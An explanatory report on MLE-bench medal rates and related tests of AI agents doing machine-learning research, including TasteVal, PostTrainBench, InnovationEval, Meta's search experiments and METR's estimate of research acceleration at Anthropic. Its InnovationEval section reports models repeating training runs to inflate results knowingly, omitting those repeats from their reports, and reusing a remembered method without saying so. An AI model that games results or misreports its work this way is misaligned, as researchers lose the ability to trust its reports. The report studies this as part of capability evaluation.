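Across the benchmark, o1-preview's medal rate with the AIDE scaffold rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview's single-attempt rate.

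With eight attempts per competition, o1-preview won a medal on 34.1% of competitions, up from 16.9% with one attempt. If it had a 16.9% chance on every competition, eight independent attempts would win at least one medal on about 77% of them. The lower actual figure means that its medals were concentrated on a minority of competitions and that repeated attempts did little for the rest.

ScienceFlow gained even less from repetition. Its best run won medals in 54 competitions, and its other two runs won none in any other competition.

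Pass@k overstates what a user would get because it counts a success if any attempt wins a medal, and only the held-out test set reveals which one did. Someone picking at random from eight o1-preview submissions would still have a 16.9% chance of choosing a medal winner. Validation scores can help, but AIDE's falling hourly medal counts show that they sometimes lead to the wrong choice. Praxist's 80.0% has the same problem because it also relies on the official grader to choose among attempts.

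### More time

More time has helped every agent for which there is a comparison, though by different amounts.

| Agent | Hours per competition | Medal rate (%) | Gain per doubling of time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with GPT-4o | 24 to 100 | 8.7 to 11.8 | 1.5 |
| PiEvolve | 12 to 24 | 52.0 to 61.3 | 9.3 |
| Pro² Agent | 24 to 48 | 70.7 to 76.0 | 5.3 |

GPT-4o won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added the rest slowly, even though Chan and colleagues raised the node limit to 5,000 for the longer run. The newer agents improved more with extra time. PiEvolve's gain is uncertain because both of its results count missing attempts as failures, which would distort the comparison if one result had more missing attempts than the other.

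Pro² Agent won four more medals in its longer run, 57 compared with 53, but it ran only once at each time limit. ScienceFlow's medal count varied by three between runs under identical conditions, so chance could explain much of Pro² Agent's gain. Pro² Agent beat the median human entry in 84.0% of competitions at both time limits. The extra time seems to have turned good solutions into medal winners without helping in competitions where the agent was far behind.

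Newer agents also win many medals early. Within four hours, ScienceFlow had a medal-level result on 35 of the 54 competitions where it ever won a medal. The developers reconstructed this count from the best results in their logs, so an agent limited to four hours might do worse.

### Hardware and cost

GPT-4o in AIDE had a medal rate of 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences small enough to be chance. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

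ScienceFlow's drop from 70.2% to 63.6% with one GPU is an estimate from its usage records, not from new runs. An agent told it had only one GPU might have chosen smaller models and still won some of the lost medals. Pro² Agent reached 70.7% with a single A100, so a score at that level doesn't require a second GPU. ScienceFlow's GPUs were also idle much of the time, averaging 27.5% utilisation in the available records.

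Model fees vary far more than medal rates. Li and colleagues report fees of $38,370 (about $512 per competition) for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and $3,054 (about $41 per competition) for Praxist with DeepSeek models. These figures exclude GPU costs.

*ScienceFlow* also found large price differences when only the model changed, in a small test with three runs per model on one competition. On that May 2022 tabular competition, GLM-5.1 cost $5.81 and scored 0.9947, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview cost about 10 cents and scored 0.9882. The competition's leaderboard is crowded, so even a small difference in score can change the rank considerably.

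Cheaper models have also made much larger searches affordable. In 2024, one pass of o1-preview over the 75 competitions took 127.5 million input tokens (the units of text a model reads). Praxist used about 115.5 billion, roughly 900 times as many. About 96% of those were repeated text that the provider had stored, and it charged much less for them.

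## What the medal rate says about automated machine-learning research

Chan and colleagues believe that a model able to solve "a large fraction" of MLE-bench can probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. If they are right, a rising medal rate is a warning sign that AI may soon speed up AI research. They didn't say how large the fraction must be. The best agents now win medals in about 71% of competitions within 24 hours, which is high enough to check the idea against other evidence.

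AI agents like those tested on MLE-bench can improve a model when people have already chosen the problem and the measure of success, but they have done much worse in early tests that ask for a new method.

### The link to safety frameworks

Chan and colleagues at OpenAI suggested using MLE-bench for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and two other companies' safety policies. It could measure autonomous capabilities under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and machine-learning research under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Their proposal doesn't show that Anthropic or Google DeepMind adopted the test. They also didn't specify a medal rate for any framework's threshold, so a score alone can't show that a model has crossed one.

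For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers shortly before MLE-bench came out. Most of them predicted that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the day would speed up AI research significantly. They also thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. On that view, agents could speed up research considerably while people still decided what to investigate.

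### Ready-made problems and metrics

Every MLE-bench competition comes with a clear problem, clean data and a fixed metric. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research may start without a clear problem statement, and that finding the right data and metric is part of the work. They argue that the competitions still test core research skills, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and debugging models that perform poorly. The problems also mattered to the people who posed them. Prizes across the 75 competitions totalled $1.95 million, and one competition asked entrants to predict how mRNA vaccines degrade.

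*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, who had also worked on MLE-bench, compared how efficiently AI models and human experts choose machine-learning experiments. Models normally saw a validation score after each experiment. To measure how much a ready-made metric helps, the researchers also ran four tasks without the metric, the validation data or the scores. In the table, 1 means that a model used computing time as efficiently as the best expert.

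| Model | Efficiency with the metric | Efficiency without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Hiding the metric cut efficiency by half or more, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts had the metric in both comparisons, so the models look worse than they would against experts who also lacked it. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the real ones poorly.

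Medal rates therefore probably overstate how well an agent would do on a problem without a metric, but a strong model can still make progress without one.

### Newer methods

Agents have newer tools than many of the original contestants had, so a problem that once took weeks of original work may now need only a standard pretrained model. Chan and colleagues partly allowed for this by basing the difficulty tiers on how hard each competition would be for an engineer today. They expect to revise the tiers as methods improve, but the medal thresholds stay the same.

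Agents' access to newer methods weakens the comparison with past contestants more than it weakens the warning about automated AI research, because an automated researcher would also have the latest methods, and applying them well is useful work. However, a medal in an old competition is poor evidence that an agent could have invented the method it used.

### Public solutions

Winners of Kaggle competitions often publish their solutions, so a model may have learned them in training. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could continue the data file from Kaggle's well-known Titanic competition, reproducing several rows correctly. They ran two tests to see whether such memorization raised medal rates.

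One test measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition. It averaged the probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each successive token in the competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts, which winners usually write. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they saw in training. GPT-4o did no better on the competitions with the highest average probabilities.

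In the other test, the researchers rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove competition names, mentions of Kaggle and unnecessary text. GPT-4o in the AIDE scaffold won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the test could have missed a drop of about two points, or roughly a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The data stayed the same, so the model might still have recognised some competitions.

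Both tests covered only GPT-4o, and Chan and colleagues say the results may not hold for later models. GPT-4o often failed to produce a valid submission, so it may have known some winning methods but been unable to carry them out. Current agents almost always submit valid files, so they could make better use of the same knowledge. Some, including Pro² Agent, also search the web as they work. The dispute over Cobra Agent, whose code resembled a winning Kaggle solution, shows how hard it is to tell a memorised method from ordinary expertise.

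Human experts also learn from published solutions, and that knowledge counts as skill if it carries over to new problems. The best way to check whether an agent's knowledge carries over is to test it on problems with no public solution. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote TasteVal's tasks from scratch and keep them secret for this reason.

### Choosing experiments

TasteVal has eight tasks, including selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent writes and runs the code, and the model reads the results and chooses the next experiment. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU.

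Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and time limits as the models, and the best attempt became the human baseline. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient.

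Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, so the result covers the other seven. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain this lead, so the strongest models have real skill at this kind of work.

None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the research literature. Nor did any of the experts' submissions, which mostly combined known methods. The tasks may not require invention, so this result does not distinguish the models from the experts.

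The models were worse than the experts at recognising chance results. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the best attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance.

Researchers could have used a medal rate to predict that models would become good at these tasks, which also involve improving a score by trial and error, but it would have been less useful for predicting how quickly. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. A medal rate is like the final score because it measures the result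 at the deadline, not how soon the agent reached it.

### Training language models

PostTrainBench measures how well agents can train raw language models into useful ones. It pairs four raw models with seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, coding and medical dialogue, and the agent trains a model for each of the 28 pairs. The score is a weighted average of the trained models' test results.

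Chen and colleagues report that Pro² Agent, which won medals in 70.7% of competitions in 24 hours, scored 30.7 on PostTrainBench, compared with 51.1 for the versions that the models' own developers had tuned for general use. The table includes four of the seven tests and the best agent in the comparison, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code.

| Test | Pro² Agent | Fable 5 | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|
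| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 5.8 | 13.3 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 64.5 | 83.5 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 50.6 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Using software tools (BFCL) | 78.6 | 73.0 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average of all seven | 30.7 | 41.8 | 51.1 |

PostTrainBench averages test scores and has no pass mark, so the 30.7 is not the percentage of tasks the agent succeeded on, and it is on a different scale from the 70.7%. The agent's score is 60% of the developers' score, but its improvement over the raw models may be less than 60% of theirs, because raw models already get some answers right.

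The agents also worked under tight limits that the developers did not face. Pro² Agent had 24 hours on one A100 GPU for each pair, and Fable 5 had 10 hours on a faster H100. But an agent could train for one test at a time, while the developers' versions had to serve many purposes. That may be how GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.4 on the software-tools test, above the developers' 85.0.

Pro² Agent can build a working training process, as its medal rate suggests. The rate does not measure how far the resulting models fall short of professional ones, because matching a professional team's work is a different standard from winning a Kaggle medal.

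### Finding a new method

InnovationEval tests whether AI can discover a new machine-learning method by itself. Owen and Bye (2026) describe its first results for the research group Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and answer "Not yet". They chose a recent paper introducing Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

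Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, and without the gains it got from repeating runs, it achieved 15%, and that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. According to their records, they knew this would inflate the result. Sol left the repeats out of its report, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. MLE-bench would not detect this, because it grades only the submission file on hidden data. A researcher who relies on an agent's report has to check the work, which reduces the time saved.

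Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention the technique in its report. This is a clear case of a current model using a remembered solution, a possibility that the 2024 tests on GPT-4o could not rule out. Astra still fell short of the original paper's score, as did Fable 5 even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text.

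Sol failed in its search for a new method, although it had the highest medal rate in the *MLExpert* comparison, 77.3% on MLE-bench Lite. A high medal rate therefore does not imply the ability to find a publishable new method. This one failure does not disprove the weaker claim by Chan and colleagues that such a model could do many open-ended tasks.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also tested open-ended work. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. They published their conclusion in an accompanying essay titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. This project and InnovationEval together cover three research questions, so these are early results.

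### Improving a search engine

Agents have already improved a machine-learning system in commercial use. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents at Meta that worked on the model that ranks the search suggestions shown before a user starts typing. In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ideas and chose seven changes. The system trained a model with each change, plus an unchanged model to show how much results varied by chance.

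Over 31 days, the agents completed 1,097 experiments and kept 325 of the changes. The work used about 360,000 GPU-hours, 200 times as many as one standard pass over MLE-bench. In a live test lasting more than a week, users who got the final model made 0.23% more searches (95% interval: 0.08% to 0.38%). Pages also took longer to appear, but the agents' objective did not include this delay.

Some of the 325 accepted changes may not have improved the model. The agents kept a change if it beat the unchanged model by at least 0.0005 on the error measure, a threshold based on the average difference between past identical runs. If those differences follow a normal distribution, a change with no effect would pass about one time in five. Li, Liang and Raj describe the acceptances as search decisions. The live test is better evidence because it compared the finished model with the existing one.

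People did much of the work that MLE-bench leaves out. In an earlier version of the project, the agents improved a measure of how well the model predicted clicks, but the gains did not reliably carry over to users. Engineers replaced the measure with one that gave more weight to what users did after clicking. They also suggested ideas when progress stalled, listed failed approaches to avoid, reviewed the final model and ran the live test.

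This project resembles MLE-bench more closely than the other evidence here, and a high medal rate would have been good reason to expect the agents to improve the measure they were given. But no one could have predicted from the medal rate whether users would search more or that pages would load more slowly. The study did not compare the agents with a team of engineers using the same computing budget, so it does not show how much faster or cheaper the agents were.

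### The pace of research at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on acceleration comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks interviewing employees and studying internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes around 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

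The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which is also a limitation of MLE-bench. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

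Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate compares progress since October 2025 with the period before it. The medal record would have suggested the opposite trend, because the best medal rates have risen more slowly since January 2026. That slowdown may be partly because the strongest models are missing from the record. A medal rate also measures what an agent can do in a day, whereas the pace of a company's research depends on its staff, its computing power and how widely it uses AI.

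Other tests have become less informative too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. METR based this judgement on a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data.
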